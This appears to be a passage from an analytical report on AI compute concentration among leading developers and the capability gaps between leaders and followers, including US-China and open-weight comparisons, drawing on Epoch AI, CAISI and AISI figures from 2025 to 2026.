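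Epoch AI is 90% confident that the 1.9 gigawatts cover computing equipment alone. If they also include cooling and other uses of power in the building, OpenAI had only a little over 1 million H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI checks the power-based estimate against spending. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, which at typical rental prices implies 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the 1.74 million estimated from power. For 2024, spending implies 506,000, compared with 384,000 from power, so the close match for 2025 may be partly luck.

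CoreWeave, the largest of the cloud companies that specialize in AI, has published figures for both power and chips, which can be used to test the conversion from one to the other. In 2024 it added 197,000 chips and 290 megawatts, or 1,472 watts per chip. Epoch AI calculates 1,454 watts per chip from the server specifications. The conversion therefore seems sound when the type of chip is known.

OpenAI, a competitor with an obvious interest in looking bigger, told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, about three quarters of OpenAI's own. Reported spending gives a lower ratio, because Anthropic paid 42% as much as OpenAI for cloud computing that year. Both ratios could be right if Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year or rented cheaper chips. Amazon's data centre in Indiana, built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100-equivalents by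 itself, so Epoch AI's total of more than a million is plausible.

Epoch AI estimates Google DeepMind's compute use by multiplying several figures. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, of which perhaps 69% were running. Its finance chief has said that about half of its machine-learning compute serves the cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models used 35% of that half and 57% of the other, or 46% overall, which gives about 1.58 million H100-equivalents. Only the split between cloud and other uses comes from Google. Meta's figure depends on a similar guess about how much of its compute goes to frontier AI and how much to choosing which posts and advertisements to show users. Epoch AI calls its range for that split "pretty rough".

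SpaceXAI's interval is narrow because SpaceX has published details of its data centres. Even so, the median is 615,000 in the September announcement and 635,000 in the documentation. The difference is harmless, but it is a reason to note the version with every figure.

Estimates of a developer's compute can depend more on which chips are counted than on how accurately they are measured. When a customer uses an OpenAI model through Microsoft's cloud, Microsoft pays for the chips and OpenAI cannot move them to research. Epoch AI excludes these chips from OpenAI's total, and including them could raise it by up to a quarter. It does count the chips that serve Anthropic's models through other companies' clouds, because Anthropic pays for those. The gap between the two developers therefore looks smaller than it would if the same rule applied to both. The figures all measure how many chips each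 developer has available, not how heavily the chips are used.

### Turning shares into an index

With the shares in hand, an analyst can summarize them in a few ways. The four-firm share is the sum of the four largest. The HHI takes account of everyone:

HHI = *s₁*² + *s₂*² + *s₃*² + …

If *n* holders are the same size, each has 100/*n* percent, and the HHI is *n* × (100/*n*)² = 10,000/*n*. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI therefore gives the effective number of holders, which is the number of equal-sized holders that would produce the same HHI. This number is easier to picture than the HHI.

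The table below uses the December 2025 medians to show each developer's share of the five developers' combined compute use and of the 16 million H100-equivalents operating worldwide.

| Developer | Share of the five | HHI points | Share of the world | HHI points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 28.4% | 809 | 10.9% | 119 |
| Google DeepMind | 25.8% | 668 | 9.9% | 98 |
| Anthropic | 19.4% | 377 | 7.4% | 55 |
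| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 16.3% | 264 | 6.2% | 39 |
| SpaceXAI | 10.0% | 101 | 3.8% | 15 |
| Total | 100% | about 2,220 | 38% | about 325 |

Counting only the five, the HHI is about 2,220, equivalent to 4.5 equal-sized holders, and the top four have 90% of the compute. The top four have only 34% of the world's operating compute. All other users would add very little to the worldwide HHI if they were all small, or about 240 points if they were sixteen users each as large as SpaceXAI. Some of their compute goes to smaller developers and to open-weight models. Much of the rest is used to recommend videos, place advertisements or run models for biology and robotics, rather than for frontier language models.

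The world figures also depend on how long chips take to install. If only 12 million H100-equivalents were operating and the five still used the same amount, their contribution would be about 580 points instead of 325.

US merger guidelines are the usual standard for interpreting an HHI. Under the edition that the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission issued in December 2023, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800 points, down from 2,500 in the 2010 edition. The five developers' HHI is between the two thresholds. Both agencies said in February 2025 that they would keep using the 2023 edition, but they can replace it without new legislation, so anyone who cites the threshold should give its date.

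That comparison means less than it appears to, because any five holders have an HHI above 1,800. The index is 2,000 if they are equal in size and higher if they are not. The guidelines apply to a market in which customers choose between suppliers, and a list of well-known developers does not define one. The guidelines also set a presumption against a merger that raises the index by more than 100 points and leaves it above 1,800. The increase is twice the product of the two companies' shares. If Anthropic bought SpaceXAI, the index would rise by about 390 points measured among the five, but only 57 measured against all AI compute.

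The HHI is also insensitive to who leads, which matters a great deal in AI. With DeepMind at the top of its interval, at 2,549, it easily overtakes OpenAI, but the index rises only to about 2,450. With DeepMind at the bottom, at 1,008, it falls behind Anthropic into third place, and the index is again about 2,220. This stability makes the index convenient for tracking the field as a whole, but not for detecting a change of leader.

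### Capacity that changes hands

In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, one of its two data centres in the Memphis area, to Anthropic. Colossus 1 had the capacity of about 280,000 H100s. Anthropic also rented part of Colossus 2, and agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for the two. Until then, SpaceX's own AI lab had used both data centres.

The rental changes the use series considerably but leaves the ownership series unchanged, because SpaceX still owns the chips. If Colossus 1 had moved from SpaceXAI to Anthropic in December 2025, Anthropic's compute would have risen by almost a quarter, and SpaceXAI's would have fallen by almost half. When *x* percentage points of the total move from a user with share *b* to one with share *a*, the HHI changes by 2*x*(*a* − *b* + *x*). Here *x* is 4.6, *a* is 19.4 and *b* is 10.0, so the HHI among the five rises by about 130. A merger with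 that effect would attract a regulator's attention, but this was a rental agreement.

Google, which owns more AI compute than any other company, also agreed to rent 110,000 of SpaceX's chips for $920 million a month from October 2026, and the model developer Reflection AI signed a smaller agreement. Ownership figures therefore understate the compute Google can use and overstate what is left for SpaceXAI. Before these two deals, Epoch AI estimated that SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026, with around 1.1 million still available to its own lab.

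These deals also make spending a less reliable guide to compute. If Google's chips are equivalent to 280,000 H100s, as Epoch AI presumes, Google pays about $4.50 an hour for each H100-equivalent. The research firm SemiAnalysis put the price of long contracts at $1.30 to $1.60 in August 2025. An analyst who applied the August 2025 price to Google's payments would estimate about three times the compute Google received.

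Datasets can also misdate such transfers. One Epoch AI table of record-setting data centres lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1 beside dates in 2024 and early 2025, more than a year before the rental began. The label is correct today, but a history built from that table would wrongly show Anthropic with a large early lead.

A user's share of compute also doesn't measure how secure its access is. Anthropic can use Colossus 1 only while its contract lasts, and SpaceX keeps ownership of the machines.

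### Projecting a share

If OpenAI and Anthropic keep renting more, they could come to use most of the world's AI compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, where their compute grows fourfold a year and the world's threefold, their joint share after *t* years is

*s(t)* = 20% × (4/3)^*t*.

That gives 27% after one year, 36% after two, 47% after three, 63% after four and 84% after five. The share doubles in ln 2 / ln(4/3) = 2.4 years, which Epoch rounds to 2.5.

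The starting point is about right, since the two developers' medians add up to 18% of the 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. The growth rates are much less certain. Growth in world compute has slowed since the boom of 2023. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) estimated that total capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) estimates that the compute sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the recent growth of total capacity at 2.6-fold a year.

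| Two developers' yearly growth | World's yearly growth | Years to double their share | Years from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 3× | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| 4× | 2.6× | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 3× | 2.6× | 4.8 | 9.7 |
| 3× | 3× | never | never |

All of these growth rates are within the range of recent estimates, yet the time to reach 80% ranges from a little over three years to never. The result depends on the ratio between two rates, and a modest error in either one changes it greatly. A projection like this can show that a high share is possible within a few years, but it is far too imprecise to predict when that would happen.

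It also has to break down eventually, because with the first pair of growth rates the share would pass 100% after 5.6 years. Long before that, OpenAI and Anthropic would run out of compute to take from other users and could grow only as fast as the industry made new chips. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold growth would then require the industry's capital spending, already near $1 trillion a year, to more than double every year. The share would level off as it approached the ceiling, even if the leaders were still getting stronger in every other way.

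### Why a rising share does not show a self-feeding lead

The projection contains no feedback loop. The two developers' compute grows fourfold each year whether their share is 20% or 60%, and their share rises only because everyone else's compute grows more slowly. Investors who funded the developers regardless of results could produce the same curve. To demonstrate a feedback loop, an observer would have to show that a developer's growth depends on its lead.

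The group's share can also rise without any single developer pulling ahead, as seems to have happened in 2025. At the end of 2024, by Epoch AI's median estimates, DeepMind used the equivalent of 420,000 H100s, OpenAI 384,000, Meta 248,000, Anthropic 209,000 and xAI 203,000. A year later, the five together used about 4.2 times as much, while the world's stock had roughly tripled, so their combined share grew by about two fifths. The HHI among them hardly changed, rising from about 2,195 to 2,220. OpenAI overtook DeepMind, and Anthropic's compute rose from 54% of OpenAI's to 68%. The 2024 figures are uncertain, with DeepMind's interval running from 214,000 to 775,000.

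There is better evidence for one part of the financial loop. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and that its compute spending was due to double in the next quarter, from about $3 billion to $6 billion. By the third quarter, spending was nearly $10 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. This fits the idea that customers' money pays for compute, although investors were also putting more money into the company. Anthropic was behind in compute, and the loop helped it close a gap, which raised the two developers' joint share.

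How developers use their chips also matters. A developer that doubles its compute to serve twice as many customers earns more money but puts no more computing power into its next model. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024. Its research compute therefore grew more slowly than its total. Research compute would be more useful than total compute for tracking whether a developer's lead helps it get further ahead, but nobody publishes regular figures for it.

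The choice of unit can change the measured trend. H100-equivalents count peak arithmetic, which is a better measure of capacity for training than for running agents, because memory and the connections between chips often limit how fast agents run. Epoch AI uses an index that accounts for these limits and finds that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. A developer with the newest hardware could therefore gain a larger share of the capacity to run agents while its share of H100-equivalents stayed the same.

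### The gap between the United States and China

The gap in AI compute is much wider between countries than between the leading developers. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American hyperscalers, according to Epoch AI. This excludes chips smuggled into China despite US export controls. Epoch AI's median estimate for those is 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Including the median estimate raises China's share to between 8% and 9%.

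One piece of evidence for the smuggling is a mismatch in trade statistics. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Most of the uncertainty about China's share comes from this illegal trade, which does not appear in company filings.

Measuring AI compute by location gives a slightly different result from measuring it by ownership. Customs records indicate that about 10% of AI compute is in China, or about 14% of the amount in the United States. China's share by either measure excludes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

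Satellite photographs can be used to check individual sites. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, examine a large data centre in Inner Mongolia that runs on Huawei's Ascend chips. They counted the rooftop cooling units and calculated how much heat these could remove, which limits how much power the servers can use. One of the three zones had too little cooling for AI servers. In the other two, four finished buildings could support 286 megawatts, and blurred fan blades and water vapour suggested that three of them were running.

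Cottier and Bye then estimated how many chips the buildings hold, assuming that each building received the models Huawei was selling four months earlier. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* adds that only about 76% of the racks in the area are occupied. This gives about 105,000 of Huawei's 910C chips, each with 0.76 times the capacity of an H100, and 8,000 of an older model. Together they have the capacity of 81,000 H100s, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about fourteen times as much capacity.

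Comparing the sites by electricity would hide part of that difference. Horinger gets the equivalent of about 480 H100s from each megawatt in use, while the data centre OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas, gets about 860, based on Epoch AI's figures. China's abundant power makes up for some of this gap, but counting megawatts would make its compute look nearly twice as large as it is.

One data centre is weak evidence about a whole country, but Cottier and Bye searched China's main hubs and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. At 7% of the size of Colossus 2, Horinger is half as large as the national totals would suggest, so China's compute is probably spread more thinly across sites. This would hinder a developer that needed a very large number of chips in one place for a training run, but would matter much less for serving customers.

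The gap seems unlikely to close soon. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, less than 8% of what it expects at Colossus 2 a year earlier. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will make roughly 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that without foreign memory chips, Huawei's output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028. Huawei's share of new compute is already well below China's share of the existing stock, so China's share will keep shrinking unless other Chinese chip makers or imports, legal or smuggled, make up the difference.

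## Measuring the capability gap between leaders and followers

Compute is only an input, and some developers build better models than others with the same amount. Chinese companies own a small share of the world's AI compute, yet their best models are only months behind American ones. Analysts call the difference in ability between a leading model and a following one the capability gap. Its apparent size depends heavily on the units they measure it in.

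### Points, months and ratios

The most direct measure of a gap is the difference in test scores. In April, CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, compared OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. Both solved 96% of the problems from one mathematics competition, but on a set of hacking challenges GPT-5.5 solved 71% and DeepSeek an estimated 32%, a gap of 39 points.

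Much of that spread comes from how hard the tests are. CAISI corrects for this with a method from educational testing, which treats models as students. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

*p* = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI estimates models' abilities and tasks' difficulties jointly from which models solved which tasks. On its reporting scale, each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12.5 times as high. GPT-5.5 should succeed 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, a gap of 43 percentage points, but the gap is less than 5 percentage points on a task that DeepSeek solves 95% of the time.

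A gap in months is the time between the leader reaching a score and the follower reaching it. It depends only on which models beat which, and when, so stretching or squeezing the scale leaves it unchanged. But new models arrive in jumps, and a follower rarely gets exactly the same score as an earlier leader. An analyst can compare it with the next leading model above it, the next one below it, or a smooth line through all of them, according to scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

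The choice of method can change the measured gap by about a month. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out on 16 July 2026 and scored 157.3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In Epoch AI's data, the first model to reach that score was 4.4 months older. The newest record-holder that Kimi K3 beat was 5.3 months older, and the fitted line gives a gap of 5.1 months.

A third option is to express the gap as a ratio. METR's "time horizon" is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate, and an analyst can divide one model's horizon by another's. Analysts can compare costs in the same way, and followers' models often cost less. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that, on tasks both models solved every time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek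 V4 Pro cost $0.28. Much of that 45-fold difference comes from the choice of an expensive American model. Against the cheaper GPT-5.4 mini, CAISI found that DeepSeek ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive, depending on the test. Cost ratios also leave out every task that only the leader can do.

### One pair of developers, two opposite trends

A gap can shrink in points while it grows by other measures. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, describes two hypothetical developers who both have a model like GPT-4 in March 2023. The leader triples its spending on training compute every year. The follower's budget stays fixed, so it gains only from cheaper hardware and better algorithms, which both developers share. With the paper's growth rates, the follower makes the same progress as the leader at about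 55% of the speed.

The table applies their constants, which include a leader's time horizon that doubles every seven months.

| Years since start | Leader's success on one-hour tasks | Follower's success | Gap in points | Follower's delay | Ratio of time horizons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51% | 29% | 22 | 11 months | 2.9 |
| 4 | 89% | 56% | 33 | 22 months | 8.5 |
| 6 | 98% | 80% | 19 | 32 months | 25 |
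| 8 | 99.8% | 92% | 7 | 43 months | 73 |

The gap in points peaks after about three and a half years and then closes, while the delay and the ratio keep growing. Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers who would read these results differently. One checks the AI's code every few hours and wants it to be right each time, so after eight years the cheaper model works almost as well for them. The other wants to hand over the longest possible job and has more reason than ever to pay for the leading model.

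Fogelson and colleagues call their curves stylized and do not offer them as forecasts. They based the trend on METR's older data and assumed it would continue smoothly.

### Why followers close in on some measures and not on others

The theory started with a narrower claim. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, studied a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. Loss falls as effective compute *C* rises, where "effective" means that better algorithms count as extra compute:

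*L(C)* = *A C*^−α + *L₀*.

They use α = 0.155 and a floor *L₀* of 1.7. Suppose both developers start with compute *C₀*, and that it grows each year by a factor *a* for the follower and a larger factor *b* for the leader. After *t* years the gap is

*A*(*aᵗC₀*)^−α − *A*(*bᵗC₀*)^−α.

Both terms shrink towards zero, so the gap must eventually vanish, even though the leader's compute grows ever larger relative to the follower's. Before that it rises to a peak, at

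*t** = ln(ln *b* / ln *a*) / (α ln(*b*/*a*)).

With their growth rates, *a* is 3.9 and *b* is 14, which puts the peak at 3.3 years. With an older estimate of α, 0.057, the peak comes at roughly a decade.

Their evidence from real models was mixed. On one knowledge test, the gap between the best model and the best cheap one had narrowed sharply by 2025. When they compared models of a fixed size instead, the gap seemed constant or growing. They also doubted that the argument would hold for models trained on their own output, or for contests in which each side looks for situations the other has not mastered.

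Fogelson and colleagues extend the argument to any measure *P(C)* that never falls as compute rises. They call a measure "meek" if the gap *P*(*bᵗC₀*) − *P*(*aᵗC₀*) goes to zero for every pair of growth rates *b* > *a* > 1, and "mighty" if it does not. A measure with an upper limit is always meek, because both developers' values of *P* approach the same limit.

For a measure with no upper limit, what happens to the gap depends on how the measure's growth compares with log log *C*, which grows extremely slowly. If the measure grows more slowly than log log *C*, the gap still vanishes. If it grows exactly like log log *C*, the gap settles at a constant, log(log *b*/log *a*). If it grows faster, the gap widens, by the same amount every year for a measure that grows like log *C* and exponentially for one that grows like a power of *C*. This classification requires growth to be reasonably regular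 in the long run.

Many familiar measures have a counterpart on the other side of the line.

| Measure | Form | Upper limit | Gap in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of questions answered correctly | e^(−*A T C*^−α) | Yes | Vanishes |
| Reliability, log(1/ε) | about α log *C* − log(*AT*) | No | Widens steadily |
| Task length at success rate *q* | about −log *q*/ε, a power of *C* | No | Widens exponentially |
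| Win rate against a fixed opponent | γ/(γ + γ₀) | Yes | Vanishes |
| Playing strength, γ | a power of *C* | No | Widens exponentially |

The first three rows come from the same errors. If an answer has *T* tokens (words or parts of words) and the model gets each one right with probability e^−*L*, where *L* is the loss above its floor, it gets the whole answer right with probability e^−*LT*. When errors are rare, the error rate ε is therefore about *LT*, so halving ε means halving *L*, which takes about 90 times as much compute. For long tasks, let ε be the chance of failure at each step. A task of *n* steps then succeeds with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, and setting this equal to a chosen success rate *q* gives *n* ≈ −log *q*/ε. Halving the errors therefore doubles the length of task a model can manage, although accuracy may rise only from 98% to 99%. Both derivations simplify by treating errors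 as independent, whereas real agents sometimes notice and correct their mistakes.

The same happens in games. A chess program on a cheap phone can now beat the world champion, so extra computing power adds almost nothing to a program's win rate against people. But the strongest programs can still improve against each other.

### Choosing a measure

The right measure depends on what the leader could do with its advantage. Some dangers arise once a model passes a fixed threshold, such as reliably guiding a novice through a dangerous laboratory procedure. For these dangers, the useful measure is the date when followers will pass the same threshold, and further improvement by the leader matters less. Export controls on chips would then delay a rival's access to the capability but not prevent it permanently. If the leader's advantage comes from completing ever longer projects, the length of the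 tasks that models can complete is a better measure, and the same controls could preserve a lead.

Other advantages depend on rank. If a contract goes to the best model, a lead of half a point is worth as much as a lead of 20 points. Fogelson and colleagues exclude such cases from their theorem because the outcome depends on both competitors' abilities. An attacker's advantage over a defender is similar. In these cases, an analyst should estimate how often one model would beat the other.

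Anyone watching for a self-reinforcing lead needs to know whether customers pay for the leader's extra capability. Fogelson and colleagues call revenue a "singularly important metric" because a leader can keep increasing its investment only if better models bring in enough money.

The theorem is only limited reassurance about concentration. It compares a developer whose budget grows exponentially with one whose budget is fixed, and a fixed budget is more realistic for a university than for Google. It also assumes that some improvements in hardware and algorithms reach everyone. Finally, it describes the long run, and in the example above the follower is still 19 points behind after six years, which is long enough for the leader to sign up most of the customers.

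The ECI is one of the unbounded measures, since scores on this kind of index rise roughly linearly with log *C*. A constant gap in ECI points therefore suggests a constant ratio of effective compute. For regular monitoring, a sensible minimum is to track the delay in months and one measure tied to the specific concern, such as the length of cyberattack a model can carry out.

### The leading companies

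Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the record ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 before then. The table uses Epoch AI's scores as of 1 September 2026. The last column shows how many months after the first model with at least that score the company released its own.

| Company | Best-scoring model | ECI | Points behind | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
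| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | – | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 6.3 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro (August) | 155.2 | 7.3 | 6.2 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 7.3 | 6.0 |

OpenAI and Anthropic were effectively tied, with everyone else five to seven points behind. The order among the rest means little, because each score has a 90% interval about four or five points wide. DeepSeek and Meta each beat GPT-5.2 Pro, from December 2025, by about a tenth of a point. If they had scored slightly lower, the same rule would have put them almost two months further back. Google's position also depends on its release calendar. Its best score in August came from Flash, its line of smaller models, while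 in February its larger Gemini 3.1 Pro was within two points of the record.

New data can also change the scores of old models, because Epoch AI fits all the results together. In the data behind its May estimate of the open-weight gap, GPT-5.5 Pro was 2.7 points ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro. By September the lead was 7.1 points, although neither model had changed. As with the compute series, an analyst should compare scores only within one version of the data.

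The frontier has since risen faster than the fitted trend. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 in November was at the top of the 164 to 174 range that Epoch's trend implied for that week. From June to November, the record rose at about 27 points a year. Anthropic's five-point lead over GPT-6 Astra would equal four months at the old pace and about two at the new one. Converting points to months requires a current rate, but two or three releases are too few to establish a new trend.

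### How often the leader changes

GPT-4 held first place on the ECI for about a year after its release in March 2023, according to Epoch AI. The next-longest stay, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* (2026) reports 17 changes of leader since February 2024 and a median stay of about seven weeks. Artificial Analysis' *2025 Year End State of AI Highlights Report* (2025) also found that the race did not consolidate in 2025.

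These figures count every change in the leading model, including those where a company replaced its own model and kept the lead. In Epoch's data through June 2026, only nine of the 17 changes moved the lead from one company to another. Between GPT-4's release and 9 June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 took the lead, OpenAI held first place for 1,020 of 1,183 days, or 86% of the time. Anthropic held it for 124 days and Google for 39. Four of the 17 changes, including the one that displaced GPT-4, were by margins of less than one point.

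The rapid changes in the leading model show that a developer must keep improving to stay in front. OpenAI's share of time in the lead shows a more durable advantage, although Anthropic still took the lead in June and again in November. Neither count shows whether the top two are pulling away from the rest. Measuring that requires tracking the gap between first and third place.

The top-ranked model may not be available to customers. ProPakistani reported that Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 soon after its release because of a US government directive.

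### Open-weight and Chinese models

Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the gap between open and closed models now overlaps heavily with the gap between China and the United States. Evaluators still measure the two gaps differently.

For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model available and finds the most recent date on which the record-holder was not significantly better. To allow for chance, it recalculates the index on many random resamples of the test results and counts the open model as having caught up if it scores higher than the record-holder in at least 5% of them. This lenient rule gives an average lag of four months, up from three from 2023 to October 2025. Requiring the open model to have the higher score gives six months. The average gap was 8 points, or nearly seven months at 14 points a year, so the six-month figure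 fits the scores better.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, scores them on its own index of general ability. Its *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) reports that the best open-weight models scored 54 on 30 April, while GPT-5.5 scored 60. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses the company's June scores to calculate a lag of 3.4 months for GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, counting from the first closed model with an equal score. By June, the best closed model was 9 points ahead of GLM-5.2.

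Among individual capabilities, the gap is best studied for hacking. In July, AISI judged that GLM-5.2 was about equal to closed models released four months earlier on short tasks, and to those released nearly seven months earlier on a long simulated attack. AISI's internal tests for most of 2025 had shown lags of 6 to 10 months. In October, Epoch AI found a lag of 6 to 7 months for the newer GLM-5.3 (*Open-weight models*). The two evaluators use different tests, so the gap may not have widened between July and October.

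Estimates for China as a whole range more widely. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found the two countries near parity, with a gap of 2.7% (reported in Caixin Global, 2026).

A percentage gap can mislead because its size depends on where the scale's zero is. On the ECI, Kimi K3 scored five points below Claude Fable 5. That is only 3.2% lower, but it represents more than four months of progress.

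The estimates also disagree partly because they use different followers. CAISI's estimate of eight months was fair for DeepSeek but too long for China's best model. CAISI is an American agency comparing American models with a rival's, so it helps that Epoch's scores support its estimate for DeepSeek. They put DeepSeek V4 Pro just below GPT-5, which was eight and a half months older. But Moonshot had released Kimi K2.6 four days before DeepSeek's model, and it scored higher, with a lag of about five months.

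In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in the text ranking on Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. Government testers' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found a much larger gap in hacking. The leading American models gained full control of the target in an average of 20 of 41 exploit tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. Kimi K3 can therefore be level with a recent flagship in conversation, four or five months behind in general ability and far behind in hacking.

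### Saturated tests and tests that models train for

A test on which every model scores nearly 100% makes the field look closer than it is. On CAISI's three mathematics tests, GPT-5.5 scored between 96% and 100% and DeepSeek V4 Pro between 96% and 97%. These tests alone would show a gap of at most three points.

Statistical indices help by giving credit for harder tasks, but they still need tasks that the best models sometimes fail. Replacing old tests with harder ones makes historical comparisons difficult because the new tests can be too hard to distinguish older models. When yaroslavvb applied the latest Artificial Analysis index to models from 2023, the models' scores bunched together near the bottom, and their order was mostly noise.

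Developers also choose which results to publish. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) describes how comparisons have moved from peer-reviewed papers to press releases and company blogs that highlight selected tests. In the results DeepSeek selected, V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI, which had fixed its list of tests in advance, found a lag of eight months.

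GPT-5.5's measured lead over DeepSeek differs widely between two software engineering tests. It was 7 points on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, and 34 on PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private. DeepSeek may have tuned its model to the public test, or PortBench may simply be better at separating strong models. These two results don't show which explanation is right, but Epoch AI reports that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than closed models do, and warns that its estimate of their lag may be too short.

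An analyst should therefore track the gap on private tests separately. If a follower closes the gap on public tests but not on private ones, at least some of the apparent catch-up may come from tuning its models to the public tests.

### Models that the public cannot test

Every figure so far describes models that outsiders could test. Developers use their newest models before releasing them and withhold some altogether, so these figures can miss an acceleration in progress. In its work at Anthropic, METR found an acceleration that was clear only when it included unreleased models.

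Anthropic's 2026 releases give a rough lower bound on the delay before the public can test a new capability. In April, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own, and that selected partners were already using it. The company first offered a model of that class to the general public on 9 June, with Claude Fable 5. Public tests were therefore about two months late, plus however long Anthropic had used the model before April. If Mythos Preview was as capable as Fable 5, it was about four points above the best public score at the start of April.

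OpenAI was running internal experiments with Astra by 7 August. Epoch's data of 1 September still contained no Astra score, and the highest public score was 162.5. GPT-6 Astra later scored 169. If the August version was nearly as good, OpenAI had a model six or seven points above the highest public score at least three and a half weeks before outsiders could measure it. Together, the two cases suggest that public tests trail the leaders' internal models by at least one to two months and four to seven points.

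Some models never receive a public score. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, according to Retraction Watch. Outsiders could check the proofs, but they could not run the model on standard tests or learn when OpenAI had first used it. Epoch AI's data also lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as unreleased, with no ECI score. For such models, an analyst can date the first published result but cannot calculate a lag from it.

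A simple correction is possible when release delays are known. If the leader holds its models back for *k* months and the follower for *m* months, then

true gap = public gap + *k* − *m*.

Between OpenAI and Anthropic, the two delays may largely cancel out. A follower that publishes its weights as soon as it can has a smaller *m*. If the leader's delay *k* is two months and the follower's delay *m* is near zero, a public lag of four to five months means a true lag of six to seven. The correction grows if security fears lead companies to hold models back longer. The public lag could then shrink while the true lag grows.

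Evidence from outside the tests can help reveal the capability of a restricted model. Bogaart and colleagues report that 21 organizations disclosed about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. Someone tracking these disclosures could have seen signs of a powerful model without having access to it. Safeguards can also hide the capability of a model that is on sale. For example, Anthropic redirects some sensitive requests from Claude Fable 5 to an older model. UK AISI and CAISI avoided this problem by testing the American models with their safeguards switched off.

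### Followers that learn from the leader

A short lag shows how quickly a follower has caught up, but not whether it could do so on its own. A follower that trains on the leader's answers depends on continued access to the leader's newest models.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a follower is five months behind a leader, both gain 14 points a year, and half of the follower's gain comes from such copying. If the leader cuts off access, the follower gains only 7 points over the next year and ends it 11 months behind. Before the cut-off, no one could have told from the follower's scores alone whether it relied on copying or progressed independently.

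Keeping a model private has the same effect, because outsiders cannot copy answers they never see. AISI warns that the four-to-seven-month lag does not predict whether open-weight models will match the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A better test of a follower's independence is to track how its lag on private tests changes in the months after a leader restricts access, and to compare that change with the change for followers that never relied on the leader's answers.

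## Measuring AI developers' dependence on cloud providers

Leading AI developers need access to other companies' chips, much as followers that learn from a leader's answers need access to its models. In November 2026 Anthropic had the highest-scoring public model, yet cloud companies owned almost all the hardware it ran on. A developer can lead without owning chips because it only needs to use them to train a model. Renting also spreads the cost over several years, whereas building a data centre means paying up front.

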